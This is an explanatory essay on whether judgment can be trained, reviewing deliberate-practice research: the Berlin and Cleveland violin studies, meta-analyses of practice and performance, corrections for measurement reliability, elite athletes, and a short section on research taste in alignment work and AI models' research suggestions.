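# Deliberate practice, expert intuition and whether judgment can be trained

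## What does it mean to train judgment?

Judgment is choosing or estimating when no rule gives the answer. A doctor uses it to decide whether a feverish child should stay in hospital overnight, and a grant-maker uses it to choose between two projects that will take ten years to show results. Both must decide before they have all the facts. For about a century, psychologists have studied how people become experts, and much of their work bears on whether training can improve judgment and how anyone would know that it had.

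In their review *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) define expertise as domain knowledge, gained through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance. "Superior" excludes people who merely reason fluently, since an astrologer can argue consistently from the stars to human affairs and still predict nothing. "Reproducible" excludes luck. If a thousand people each call ten coin tosses, about eleven of them will get nine or more right without any skill. If all thousand had first taken a course in calling coins, those eleven would probably credit the course for their results.

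Anyone who claims that a course has trained judgment needs a score that does not depend on how convincing the trainees sound, enough scored judgments for luck to even out, and a comparison with similar people who did not take the course. The score is often hard to get. A manager who hires one applicant out of forty, for example, never learns how the other thirty-nine would have done.

### Judgment, knowledge and motor skill

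A medical student who learns from a textbook which drug treats which infection gains knowledge. Somebody else has worked out the answer, and an examiner can mark it right or wrong. A tennis player who learns to hit a drop shot, a soft shot that falls just over the net, gains a motor skill. Deciding whether to play the drop shot when the opponent is two steps behind the baseline and the wind is picking up is judgment, and a player who hits the shot well can still be bad at choosing when to use it.

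In practice the three are mixed. Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *Good judgement and its components*, splits good judgment into an understanding of the world and a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb for thinking. On that account, knowledge is part of good judgment, which makes the results of training harder to interpret. A course full of facts about the oil market may well improve people's forecasts of the oil price without changing how they weigh evidence, in which case there is no reason to expect them to get better at forecasting elections.

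80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, defines judgment more narrowly in *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*, as "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions". It distinguishes judgment from intelligence, which it likens to processing speed, arguing that very bright people often make dumb decisions. That argument rests on everyday observation rather than research, but the distinction matters for training because judgment seems easier to improve than raw intelligence.

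People reach some judgments slowly, by reasoning, while others, called intuitions, come to mind without conscious reasoning. Whether an intuition rests on skill depends largely on where and how the person learned.

### How researchers measure improvement

Most of the evidence is reported as a few statistics. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together across a group of people. It ranges from −1, where more of one always goes with less of the other, to +1, where more of one always goes with more of the other. Squaring it gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people on one measure that goes with their differences on the other. A correlation of 0.5 explains 25% of the variance and leaves 75% to other causes and measurement error.

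*Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) discusses a case from a chess club in Buenos Aires. Ninety members reported their lifetime practice, which correlated with their tournament ratings at 0.42. That is a medium to large correlation by the usual rule of thumb in psychology (0.10 is small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large), but it explains only 18% of the variance in ratings. Both descriptions are correct, and people on opposite sides of an argument tend to choose the one that supports their view.

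"Explained" here means a statistical association, not a cause, since strong players may study more because they are strong and enjoy it. A measure can also be useful when it explains only a modest share of the variance. 80,000 Hours cites a correlation of about 0.7 between intelligence and what the psychologist Keith Stanovich calls rationality, roughly the ability to avoid common errors of reasoning. Squaring 0.7 gives 49% of the variance, so intelligence is a good guide to who reasons well but leaves about half of the differences unexplained.

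Researchers who compare a trained group with an untrained one usually report a standardised effect size. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the trained group averages 75 on a test, the untrained group averages 70, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 69% of the untrained group. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different tests.

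The number of people in a study matters as much as the size of the effect it finds. With twenty people in each group, an estimated effect of 0.5 standard deviations has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 1.1, so the course could be anything from slightly harmful to very helpful.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right. Of 100 statements that a well-calibrated person makes at 80% confidence, about 80 should be true. Weather forecasters are known for good calibration. Larrick and Feiler report that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, whereas people in general are right only about 70% of the time when they feel 90% sure.

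Good judgment requires both calibration and what researchers call resolution, which in weather forecasting is the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

Weather forecasters get better feedback than most other professionals, where feedback means information about how a judgment turned out. A forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, and makes another forecast the next day. Someone choosing which health charity to fund may never find out clearly whether they chose well. Global health has relatively good data, yet 80,000 Hours points out that researchers have argued at length over the cost-effectiveness of something as simple as deworming.

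Transfer is improvement on a task other than the one a person trained on. It is called near transfer when the two tasks are much alike and far transfer when they are not. A driver who learned in one city will probably manage in another, but thousands of hours of commuting do not prepare a driver for a professional motor race. According to Larrick and Feiler, superior performance in one domain rarely carries over to another. Skill at escaping checkmate is unrelated to skill at detecting fraud, and a person may know to cut losses in investments but not in relationships.

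### Alignment research and research taste

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers often discuss research taste, the judgment that guides open-ended decisions, from choosing a problem to interpreting an odd result. The *Research Taste* entry on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, describes it as an intuition that guides people towards productive lines of inquiry. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

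Whether people can train this ability has become pressing because AI systems now do so much of the other work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the AI company develops its own models, reports that writing code and running an experiment take almost no human time. People still decide which experiments are worth running, but Anthropic lists research taste as a human advantage only "for now". Its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time. The best model of five months earlier had scored 51%, so models have improved on this test. The result does not show that they have better judgment than researchers in general, because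 the staff deliberately chose moments where the researcher had gone astray.

The comparison is fairer on Jaffe and Sherburn's eight machine-learning tasks, where the best model needed on average less than half the computing time that the best human expert on each task needed to reach the same score. The size of the lead is uncertain because there were so few tasks (the estimate is 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a range from 1.15 to 4.37). The designers had also picked these tasks for their quick feedback.

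Much alignment work has no such feedback. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that some of it consists of forecasting the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet, and a poor choice of direction at the start can waste a great deal of time. They asked ten safety researchers to score 135 model-written research proposals. The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed their differences in pairs and the analysis kept only the judgments they felt strongly about.

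How often researchers agree limits how often they can be right. If one of two proposals really is better, two people who disagree about which one cannot both be correct. At 53% agreement, the average researcher was right at most about three times in four, and possibly much less often, since two people can agree and both be wrong.

### Three claims about practice

People who argue about training often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

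One claim is that practice improves the person who does it, which hardly anyone disputes. Hambrick and colleagues, who are among the sharpest critics of the theory that practice accounts for expert performance, treat it as settled. They cite a college student who spent more than 200 hours memorising strings of random digits and went from a typical span of 7 digits to 79. To test such a claim, researchers measure the same people before and after practice, preferably alongside others who did not practise. But the student could check each answer against the correct one within seconds, so this progress is weak evidence that practice would do as much for somebody choosing research projects.

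Even if practice improves each person's skill, it doesn't follow that practice explains the differences in skill between people. Suppose three chess students each gain one point of skill for every ten hours of study. They start at 60, 40 and 20 points and study for 100, 200 and 300 hours respectively, so they finish at 70, 60 and 50. All three improved at the same rate, yet the student who practised most is the worst player, and the correlation between practice and skill is −1. Had they all started at 20, the same hours would have produced a correlation of +1. This is why Hambrick and colleagues insist that improvement within a person has no direct bearing on the correlation across people. The long dispute over deliberate practice, which is designed by a teacher and gives immediate feedback, is mostly about that correlation.

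Real classrooms show a pattern similar to that of the imaginary chess students. In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) analysed more than 15,000 students using a mathematics tutoring program. In a lesson on the areas of figures, each opportunity to practise a skill raised the typical student's score by about 0.30, on a scale that tracks the odds of answering correctly. The 25th and 75th percentiles of starting scores were about 0.85 apart on that scale, while those of gains per opportunity were only 0.014 apart.

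The head start was equal to about three practice opportunities, and differences in learning speed hardly mattered. Ken Koedinger, the psychologist whose team first reported the pattern, said in The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* that students start and end in different places while "making progress at the same rates".

The evidence that students learn at nearly identical rates is much weaker than the evidence that they start at very different levels. Simpson and colleagues warn that the statistical model is new and needs more evaluation, and its estimate of how much learning rates vary depends on which of a student's attempts the analyst includes.

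The remaining claim is that practice at one task improves performance at another. Most courses in judgment depend on it, because trainees practise on puzzles, past cases or forecasts and then return to jobs that look different. Testing it means training people on one task and scoring them on another, again with an untrained group for comparison, because even a large gain on the practice task doesn't show that the skill transfers. Larrick and Feiler found little research on whether anyone makes superior decisions across domains. An alignment researcher relies on such transfer when practising on experiments that finish overnight in the hope of choosing better among projects whose worth may not be clear for years.

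## What is deliberate practice?

Steve Faloon, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University with an average memory, learned to memorise random digits. Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, describe reading digits to him at one per second and having him repeat them in order. They lengthened the next string when he was right and shortened it when he was wrong, so he always worked close to his limit. By the fourth day he could recall eight or nine digits, and he told them he could go no further.

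On the fifth day Faloon got past ten digits. He was a serious distance runner and had started to hear the digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages for groups that didn't work as times, so that 896 became a very old man, aged 89.6. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, an excerpt from his book *Peak*, Ericsson recalls that Faloon then got stuck at 22 digits. He was holding four groups of four and repeating the last six digits to himself, and when he tried to add a fifth group he lost track of the order. Mixing groups of four with groups of three took him to 34 digits. After 264 sessions over two years he reached 82, an improvement of more than 1,000%.

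His short-term memory had not grown. Early in the training, Chase and Ericsson gave him strings of digits that he could not turn into running times, and his average fell by about 20%. When they gave him strings in which every group of digits could be a running time, his average rose by more than 25%. His memory for strings of letters did not improve. *Can short-term memory be trained?* (2019) gives the same explanation for other people who have increased their digit span: they learn to use long-term memory, while their short-term memory capacity stays about the same.

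Hours of practice alone did not produce the gain either. Another trainee, who heard the digits as dates and times of day, never found a way to keep more than four groups in order. She stalled at about 18 digits and gave up after about 100 hours. A second runner, who learned Faloon's method, reached 68 digits in 286 sessions. Three trainees are too few to show how many people could do this.

If a few hundred hours could do this for an ordinary student, perhaps practice also explained the abilities of great musicians and chess players, which most people put down to talent. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes Ericsson's next project as a search for similar improvements in everyday life. He and two colleagues reviewed a century of laboratory research on learning, which showed that people improved when they concentrated on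 a task, got immediate feedback and tried again. They then looked for a field that already trained people this way and chose classical music, where teachers have been refining their methods for centuries.

### The Berlin violinists

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) compared thirty violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of them made up the "best" group. Ten "good" violinists came from the same department. Another ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mostly produced teachers. The researchers matched the groups for age and sex. The average student was 23 and had started at about eight.

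The students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they began. They also kept a diary for a week and rated 22 activities, including housework. They gave practising alone 9.8 out of 10 for its relevance to improvement and playing alone for fun 5.7, though the two would look much the same to anyone watching. In the diary week, the two stronger groups practised alone for about 24 hours, in sessions that averaged 80 minutes, while the future teachers practised for nine hours. The stronger groups also took more naps. The researchers had predicted that students would find practice hard and not very enjoyable. The students did find it hard, but they gave it 7.2 out of 10 for pleasure, a little above the average for all 22 activities.

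By age 20, the best violinists had accumulated an average of more than 10,000 hours of practice, the good ones about 7,800 and the future teachers about 4,600 (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014, *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*). Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among experts.

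That is a strong conclusion to draw from thirty people's memories of their childhood. The two stronger groups estimated that they practised about 30 hours in a typical week, but their diaries recorded 24. The future teachers overestimated by a similar amount, so the comparison between groups may still hold. A bigger problem is that nobody assigned these children to practise more or less, so some of the extra hours may be a result of skill rather than its cause, as with the chess players in Buenos Aires.

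### A week of deliberate practice

Ericsson and colleagues coined the term "deliberate practice" for exercises that a teacher designs for a student to do between lessons. For example, a teacher might design an exercise for a violin student who keeps missing a leap to a high A in a concerto. Ericsson and Harwell list four criteria for deliberate practice.

Deliberate practice requires a qualified teacher to choose the work for the individual student. For example, a violin teacher hears that a student's high note is slightly flat every time, and sees that the student's thumb lags behind as the hand moves up the neck. The teacher has met this fault before and knows an exercise that usually cures it. To be qualified, a teacher needs methods that work as well as long experience. Ericsson (2020) remarks in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, his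 last statement of the definition, that motivated students of an experienced Tarot teacher are very unlikely to get better at predicting their clients' futures. The requirement that methods work is a serious difficulty in fields that have no agreed standard of performance.

The student also needs a goal they can hold in mind, so the teacher plays the leap in tune and at full speed until the student can imagine exactly how it should sound, even though they cannot yet play it that way. An instruction like "Play it with more confidence" would be useless here.

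An exercise in deliberate practice has to give immediate feedback. For example, a string player practicing alone can play a high A together with the open A string, which sounds an octave lower. If the high note is even slightly out of tune, the two clash, and the player hears the mistake straight away instead of finding out at the next lesson.

Finally, the student makes repeated attempts, adjusting each one based on the last. Moving the thumb sooner makes the note sharp, so the student tries moving it a little later. By Wednesday the leap is reliable at half speed, and by Friday the student has added back the notes on either side of it. Playing the whole concerto would have given the student only one attempt at the leap about every half hour. Ericsson and colleagues make the same point about baseball, where a batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game but several hundred in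 a practice session of the same length.

The following Monday the teacher notices that the student now slows down just before the leap, and sets an exercise for that. (Ericsson's 2020 version has five criteria, because he lists separately that learners must be able to do the task by themselves.)

### Mental representations and habit

Ericsson explained why this works in terms of what he called mental representations. The violinist has an idea of the sound they want, hears the sound they are making and knows roughly which movements would bring the two closer. Practice makes all of this more precise. A beginner may notice only that the leap went wrong, while a better player hears that the note was flat and came late, and knows what to change. Advanced students can therefore do much of their work alone.

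People learn most everyday skills so that they can do them without thinking, which is the opposite of the aim in deliberate practice. A new driver thinks about every gear change and after a few months no longer does, which leaves more attention for the road. But it is hard to correct something you no longer notice doing. The Nautilus excerpt describes a weekend tennis player who keeps automatically missing the same awkward backhand, because the shot comes up too rarely and unexpectedly to work on. Ericsson argued that experts avoid this kind of habit and keep looking for finer control.

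There is some evidence that people stop improving well short of their limits. Ericsson and colleagues cite an old study of typesetters with about ten years' experience, whose performance rose by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when they could earn a bonus. Some of the gain may have come from extra effort rather than skill, but ten years of daily work had clearly not brought them to their best.

The evidence for mental representations comes largely from memory tests. Chase and Ericsson describe research in which chess masters looked at a position for five to ten seconds and could then reproduce it almost perfectly, while novices remembered three or four pieces. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters did as badly as everyone else. So masters have rich knowledge of chess positions that they can use very quickly. The test does not show whether they got it from deliberate practice or from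 playing thousands of games.

A student can also have a good teacher and a well-chosen exercise and still not improve. Ericsson describes young piano students who made no progress although a teacher supervised their training. On video, they hit the same sequence of keys over and over. Someone who counted only their hours would have recorded this as deliberate practice. The example is a fair warning about counting hours, but requiring concentration also makes the theory harder to test, since its supporters can explain almost any disappointing result by saying the practice lacked it.

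### Purposeful and naive practice

Much useful practice has a clear goal, feedback and repeated attempts, but no teacher who knows proven methods. Ericsson called this purposeful practice. Ericsson and Harwell's examples include chess players who analyse positions alone and people who train seriously for Scrabble or darts. Faloon's training, which inspired the theory of deliberate practice, was purposeful rather than deliberate practice, because nobody knew how to teach digit memory when he started.

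Naive practice is just doing the activity, such as playing tennis with friends or carrying out one's job. In an imaginary conversation in the Nautilus excerpt, a music student practises for an hour a day and still gets a C. The student played the test piece ten or twenty times the night before and thinks one or two of those were correct. When the teacher asks how they practised, the student replies, "I just played it." Most experience at work is naive practice, so on Ericsson's account someone who has spent twenty years in a job has not been training for all that time.

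Ericsson did not distinguish consistently between deliberate practice and purposeful practice. Hambrick and colleagues quote him as saying in 1998 that a teacher "or the performers themselves" could design deliberate practice, and elsewhere that it requires a teacher. Ericsson replied that by "or" he had meant "and/or", since advanced students work out the details of what their teachers set. Requiring a teacher also fits poorly with his own violin study, which counted all practice alone, whoever had designed it. The disagreement matters because the definition determines which studies belong in the meta-analyses that estimate how much practice explains differences in performance.

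### The 10,000-hour rule

Most people who have heard of this research know it through Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* (2008), which called ten thousand hours "the magic number" for true expertise. That is close to the average practice time of the best Berlin violinists by age 20, but they were still students then, and nothing special happened at that point. Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours. Faloon needed little more than 100 one-hour sessions to remember more digits than anyone before him.

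Gladwell also counted hours that weren't deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell complain that his book never mentions the concept and that its examples include public performances and paid work. A reader could easily conclude that anyone who does something for long enough will become an expert, which is close to the opposite of what Ericsson believed.

Ericsson contributed to the confusion. In a *Harvard Business Review* article quoted by Hambrick and colleagues, he and his co-authors wrote that even the most gifted performers need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense training before they win international competitions. This is a minimum for reaching the very top, but it is easy to see why people took it to mean that anyone who puts in the hours will get there.

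### Repeating the violin study

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the Berlin study with three groups of 13 violin students in Cleveland. The Berlin interviewers had told students the purpose of the study and may have known which group each student belonged to, either of which could have biased the estimates towards the expected answer. In Cleveland, the interviewers did not know which group each student was in, and the students did not know the study's purpose. Macnamara and Maitra also asked separately about teacher-designed practice, which the original study had not measured. The table gives the average hours each group had accumulated by age 18.

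| Group | Berlin, practice alone | Cleveland, practice alone | Cleveland, teacher-designed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Least accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

In both cities the least accomplished students had practised much less than the others. But in Cleveland the best violinists had, if anything, practised less than the good ones, although the difference was small and could be due to chance. Practice explained 26% of the variance in skill in Cleveland, compared with 48% in Berlin. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Berlin figure comes from pooling the two stronger groups and comparing them with the weakest, while the Cleveland figure comes from comparing all three. The Cleveland estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 44%.

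Ericsson objected in Smithsonian Magazine that there was no objective difference between the good and the best violinists in Cleveland. Competition records lend his objection some support. The best had successfully entered 13 competitions on average and the good 9, a gap that could be chance, whereas in Berlin the averages were 2.9 and 0.6. If the two Cleveland groups were equally skilled, the theory would predict similar amounts of practice. Still, professors had picked out the best students in both cities, and Ericsson's team had relied on their opinion in Berlin.

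Ralf Krampe, who also co-wrote the original study, told the magazine that hours alone do not determine how good someone becomes, but that he still considered deliberate practice "by far the most important factor". The Cleveland result is consistent with that view, because a factor that explains 26% of the variance can be the most important if no other explains as much. But it does not "largely" account for the differences between people.

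The 1993 paper had also claimed that someone who has practised less cannot catch up with the best, provided the best keep practising as hard as they can. Macnamara and Maitra point out that this did not fit even the Berlin data. Ericsson later published a 95% interval of 2,894 to 11,926 hours for the best group's practice by age 18, so at least one of the best violinists had probably practised less than some of the good ones. More recent research also conflicts with the claim. In Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best*, Macnamara says that world-class performers often start later than national-class ones and accumulate less practice in their own discipline, but more in others.

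The Cleveland students' answers about teacher-designed practice fit poorly with the strict definition. Such practice explained 23% of the variance, no more than practising alone did, and the students rated it slightly less relevant to improvement (9.4 out of 10, against 9.9). But these violinists had begun lessons at about five or six and had studied with five teachers on average, so even the exercises they made up drew on years of instruction. The comparison cannot show how well someone who had never had a teacher would do.

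## How much do differences in practice explain?

The Berlin and Cleveland studies had only 69 violinists between them. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) looked more broadly in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives the larger ones more weight. They screened 9,331 articles and found 88 studies that compared people's accumulated practice with their performance. These studies contained 157 correlations from 11,135 people. Because Ericsson had not always required a teacher, they counted any activity designed to improve performance as deliberate practice, whoever had designed it.

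The average correlation was 0.35, so practice explained 12% of the variance in performance. The three researchers later published a correction, *Corrigendum* (2018). Hambrick and colleagues report the corrected figures as an average correlation of 0.38 and 14% of the variance explained.

| Field | Correlations | People | Variance explained (2014) | Variance explained (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
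| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | less than 1% | 1% |
| All | 157 | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

The overall average depends heavily on which fields researchers studied. Half of the participants came from education studies, which mostly compared university students' hours of study with their grades. The correlation in these studies was weak, which is not surprising, because a student who already knows the material can get a good grade with little work. Without these studies, the average would be higher.

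Practice explained more of the variance in performance for predictable activities, where repeating an action tends to bring the same result. According to the 2014 paper, it explained 24% for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an in-flight emergency.

The result also depended on how researchers counted hours. Practice explained 20% of the variance when they interviewed people about their past, 12% when they used questionnaires and 5% when people kept a log at the time. Macnamara and colleagues suspect that the logs are more accurate, and so the true relationship is weaker than their average. But Ericsson and Harwell point out that no study has used diaries covering an expert's whole development. Even an accurate log of one semester can miss most of the practice that made someone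 good.

### The figure for professions

Most people who want to train their judgment want to use it at work, and the figure for professions is by far the weakest in the table. It comes from seven correlations in four occupations: computer programming, flying military aircraft, refereeing soccer and selling insurance. The average correlation was 0.05, with a p-value of 0.62, meaning that if practice and performance were unrelated, a result at least this far from zero would turn up 62% of the time. The correlation and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.25, so accumulated practice might explain none of the variance in performance or as much as 6%.

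Three of the seven correlations came from a single study of referees, and one of those was the lowest of all 157. The researchers who ran that study said that most of the hours they had counted were not relevant to making accurate calls, and suggested that referees look for ways to practise decisions outside matches.

In the insurance study, sales performance correlated at 0.13 with accumulated practice, 0.21 with current practice and 0.37 with the number of cases a salesperson had handled. Hambrick and colleagues count the last result against the theory of deliberate practice, because handling cases is ordinary work. That correlation may also arise because good salespeople attract more customers. Either way, these studies provide very little evidence on whether a well-designed course would help a programmer or a pilot.

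### Ericsson's reply

Ericsson and Harwell argue that most of the 88 studies did not measure deliberate practice. One study of athletes recorded hours spent watching the sport on television as well as hours of individual coaching. International athletes had received eight times as much coaching as state-level athletes, who had watched the sport on television nearly twice as much. The meta-analysis combined all the activities, which hides the difference that matters most to the theory.

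They therefore went through the 157 correlations again and kept only those that met three criteria. The study had to measure reproducibly superior performance, which excluded course grades and coaches' opinions of their own players. The practice had to be aimed at the performance it measured, so hours spent preparing concert pieces did not count if the test was sight-reading. And people had to have practised alone or under individual supervision.

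Only 14 correlations were left: five from games, five from sports, three from music and one from spelling competitions. None came from the professions. The average was 0.54, which means practice explained 29% of the variance, about twice the corrected figure for all 88 studies. After Ericsson and Harwell adjusted for measurement error, practice explained 61%.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

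Few adults can say exactly how many hours a week they practised when they were twelve. Random errors of this kind make a correlation look weaker than it is, and psychologists have a standard way to correct for them. They first estimate the reliability of each measure, which is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. A common method is to measure the same people twice and correlate the two sets of results. The corrected correlation is then:

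*corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of practice measure × reliability of performance measure)*

Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance. To correct the variance explained for measurement error, one divides it by the product of the two reliabilities, 0.48. The observed correlation of 0.54 corresponds to the published figure of 29% of variance explained, and dividing that by 0.48 gives the published corrected figure of about 61%.

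Unreliable measures also limit the correlation that a study can expect to find. If practice completely determined performance, the corrected correlation would be 1, but with these reliabilities the observed correlation would be only √0.48, or 0.69. Practice would appear to explain 48% of the variance instead of all of it. On Ericsson and Harwell's assumptions, then, 29% is more than half of the most they could have expected to find.

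Whether practice explains more or less than half of the differences depends on the assumed reliabilities. Hambrick and colleagues note that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8, or even higher. If both reliabilities are 0.8, practice explains 46% of the variance in the 14 correlations, and if both are 0.9, it explains 36%. Ericsson and Harwell's choice of 0.6 is an educated guess with some evidence behind it. Chess players' estimates of their weekly study in the current year correlated at 0.60 with their diaries, and memories from fifteen years earlier are probably less accurate.

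The formula also assumes that the errors are random. If accomplished violinists overestimate their childhood practice because they assume they worked hard, the observed correlation will be too high, and the correction will raise it further.

Even after correcting for measurement error, with both reliabilities set at 0.8, Macnamara and colleagues found that practice explained less than 1% of the variance in professional performance.

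### The critics' answer

Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson kept changing his standard of evidence. In an earlier commentary he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies. The 2019 reanalysis classed eight correlations as deliberate practice, seven of which came from studies he had rejected. He had rejected his own study of darts players, which he cited as evidence for deliberate practice in a chapter published the same year.

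This is a serious problem, because anyone who decides which studies count after seeing the results can unintentionally push the average up or down. Still, it is reasonable to exclude studies that measure expertise by course grades or practice by time spent watching television, because both are poor measures.

Hambrick and colleagues also point out that the reanalysis does not support Ericsson's claim that deliberate practice is the "gold standard". Practice guided by a teacher correlated with performance at 0.56, and practice without one at 0.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only eight correlations of one kind and six of the other, a modest advantage for teacher-guided practice would have been hard to detect.

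The two sides disagree less than the tone of their papers suggests. If both reliabilities are 0.8, practice explains about 23% of the variance in the full set of studies and 46% in Ericsson and Harwell's selection. On either figure, practice is important but leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

Some of the differences that practice doesn't explain are associated with general cognitive ability. Hambrick and colleagues cite a study in which general intelligence explained about 30% of the differences in how fast beginners learned a simple piano piece. Among 10,088 military personnel in 31 jobs, the correlation between an aptitude test and hands-on job performance fell from 0.34 to 0.21 with early experience and then levelled off. Ericsson argued that ability matters less as people acquire specialised skills. The early fall in the military correlation fits his argument, but ability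 still mattered after the correlation levelled off.

### Why training can work and explain little

Suppose each hour of training adds one point to everyone's score on a test, and that other factors make scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. A company gives its staff an average of 40 hours of training, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. Training then contributes a variance of 4 (2 squared) and everything else contributes 100 (10 squared). Training therefore explains only 4/104, or about 4%, of the variance in scores, even though it raised the average score by 40 points.

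At a second company, training hours vary much more, with a standard deviation of 10. Training now explains 100 of the 200 units of variance, or 50%, although each hour has the same effect as before. If everyone at the first company had trained for exactly 40 hours, training would have explained none of the variance there.

Statisticians call this problem restriction of range, and the 2014 meta-analysis contains an example. Ericsson and Harwell found that it included largely the same group of pianists twice. One paper analysed the experts and amateurs together, and its correlation was the second highest of the 157. Another analysed the two groups separately, using a task easy enough for amateurs, and the correlations ranked 155th for the experts and 130th for the amateurs.

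Counting hours also treats every hour as equally useful, so it can miss the benefit of practice that maintains skill without improving it. In the same research on pianists, older professionals had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and young experts for 17,927, but the older group did not play better. Much of the older group's practice since leaving the academy had gone into maintaining their skill, and age may have held some of them back.

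A correlation can also overstate the effect of practice if abler people practise more, as may have happened among the Buenos Aires chess players. Hambrick and colleagues cite a large twin study in which genetic differences accounted for about half of the variance in how much people had practised music. This may be partly because musical children are drawn to practising.

An experiment that assigns only some people to training avoids these problems, but Macnamara and colleagues left such experiments out because they were studying differences in how much people had practised. Their result is a poor guide to whether a particular course works. An employer considering a course should look for a trial of it, even a fairly small one, before looking at the meta-analysis.

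### Elite athletes

According to the original theory, practice was closely related to individual differences "even among elite performers". Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016) tested this in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports*, using 63 correlations from 2,765 athletes. Practice explained 18% of the variance in performance overall. Among adults, it explained 29% in groups that mixed elite and lesser athletes, 19% in groups below elite level and 1% among the elite, who competed at national level or above.

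Restriction of range would produce much the same pattern, since elite athletes have nearly all practised a great deal. The 1% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from only six correlations with 228 athletes. The researchers had excluded another correlation because it came to 1.15, and a correlation can't exceed 1. If they had kept it, the figure would have been 8%. Ericsson (2016) calculated a correlation of 0.92 from the same study, using only individual training led by a coach, and complained that the meta-analysis had left it out.

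Still, the result counts against the claim that practice separates elite performers from one another. In one of the studies, Olympic gold medallists in field hockey had practised for 3,556 hours on average, compared with 4,118 for players in the top four national divisions who had not succeeded internationally. The difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Skilled athletes had not started their sport earlier than less skilled ones either. In a reply to Ericsson, *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016), the critics agreed with him that studies following people over time would help.

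### Early specialisation and the world's best

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* that the very best performers tend to try several activities as children and specialize later. If hours of practice mattered most, choosing one activity early and sticking to it should work better. Their review, which Hambrick and Macnamara co-wrote, covers 34,839 top performers in sport, science, music, chess and other fields.

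The world-class athletes had started their main sport later and practised it less, which fits the pattern that Macnamara described to Scientific American. On average, they had also practised two other sports over nine years. German Nobel laureates in the sciences had worked in more disciplines than winners of the country's highest science award and had taken longer to get their first professorship. Across sport, science and music, world-class performers had more practice outside their main discipline, by 0.39 to 0.58 standard deviations.

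The review also reports that top young performers and top adults are "nearly 90%" different people. This figure is easy to misread because it is a share of the two groups combined. In sport, 18% of international juniors went on to compete internationally as adults, and 28% of international adults had competed internationally as juniors. For every 100 international juniors, then, 18 succeed as adults. If those 18 make up 28% of the adults, there are about 64 adults, and 146 different people in total. Only 18 of the 146, or 12%, belong to both groups, and the other 88% belong to just one. Early success is still a very good sign, because the odds of reaching international adult level were about 49 times higher for international juniors than for other young athletes.

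The most debated finding is that, among the highest adult performers, the better ones had been worse when young. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), calls this "the mechanical consequence of selection". Suppose a squad admits anyone whose junior and adult scores add up to at least 15. A player with an adult score of 9 needs only 6 as a junior, while a player with an adult score of 6 needs 9. Within the squad, the better adults tend to have weaker junior records, even if good juniors usually become good adults in the population as a whole. A preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, makes a similar argument about research on elite performers in general.

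Güllich and colleagues reply to a different objection, that restriction of range explains their results. They are right that a restricted range would normally weaken a positive correlation rather than reverse it. But selection like that in the squad example can reverse it, if early success helps people get into the group that researchers study.

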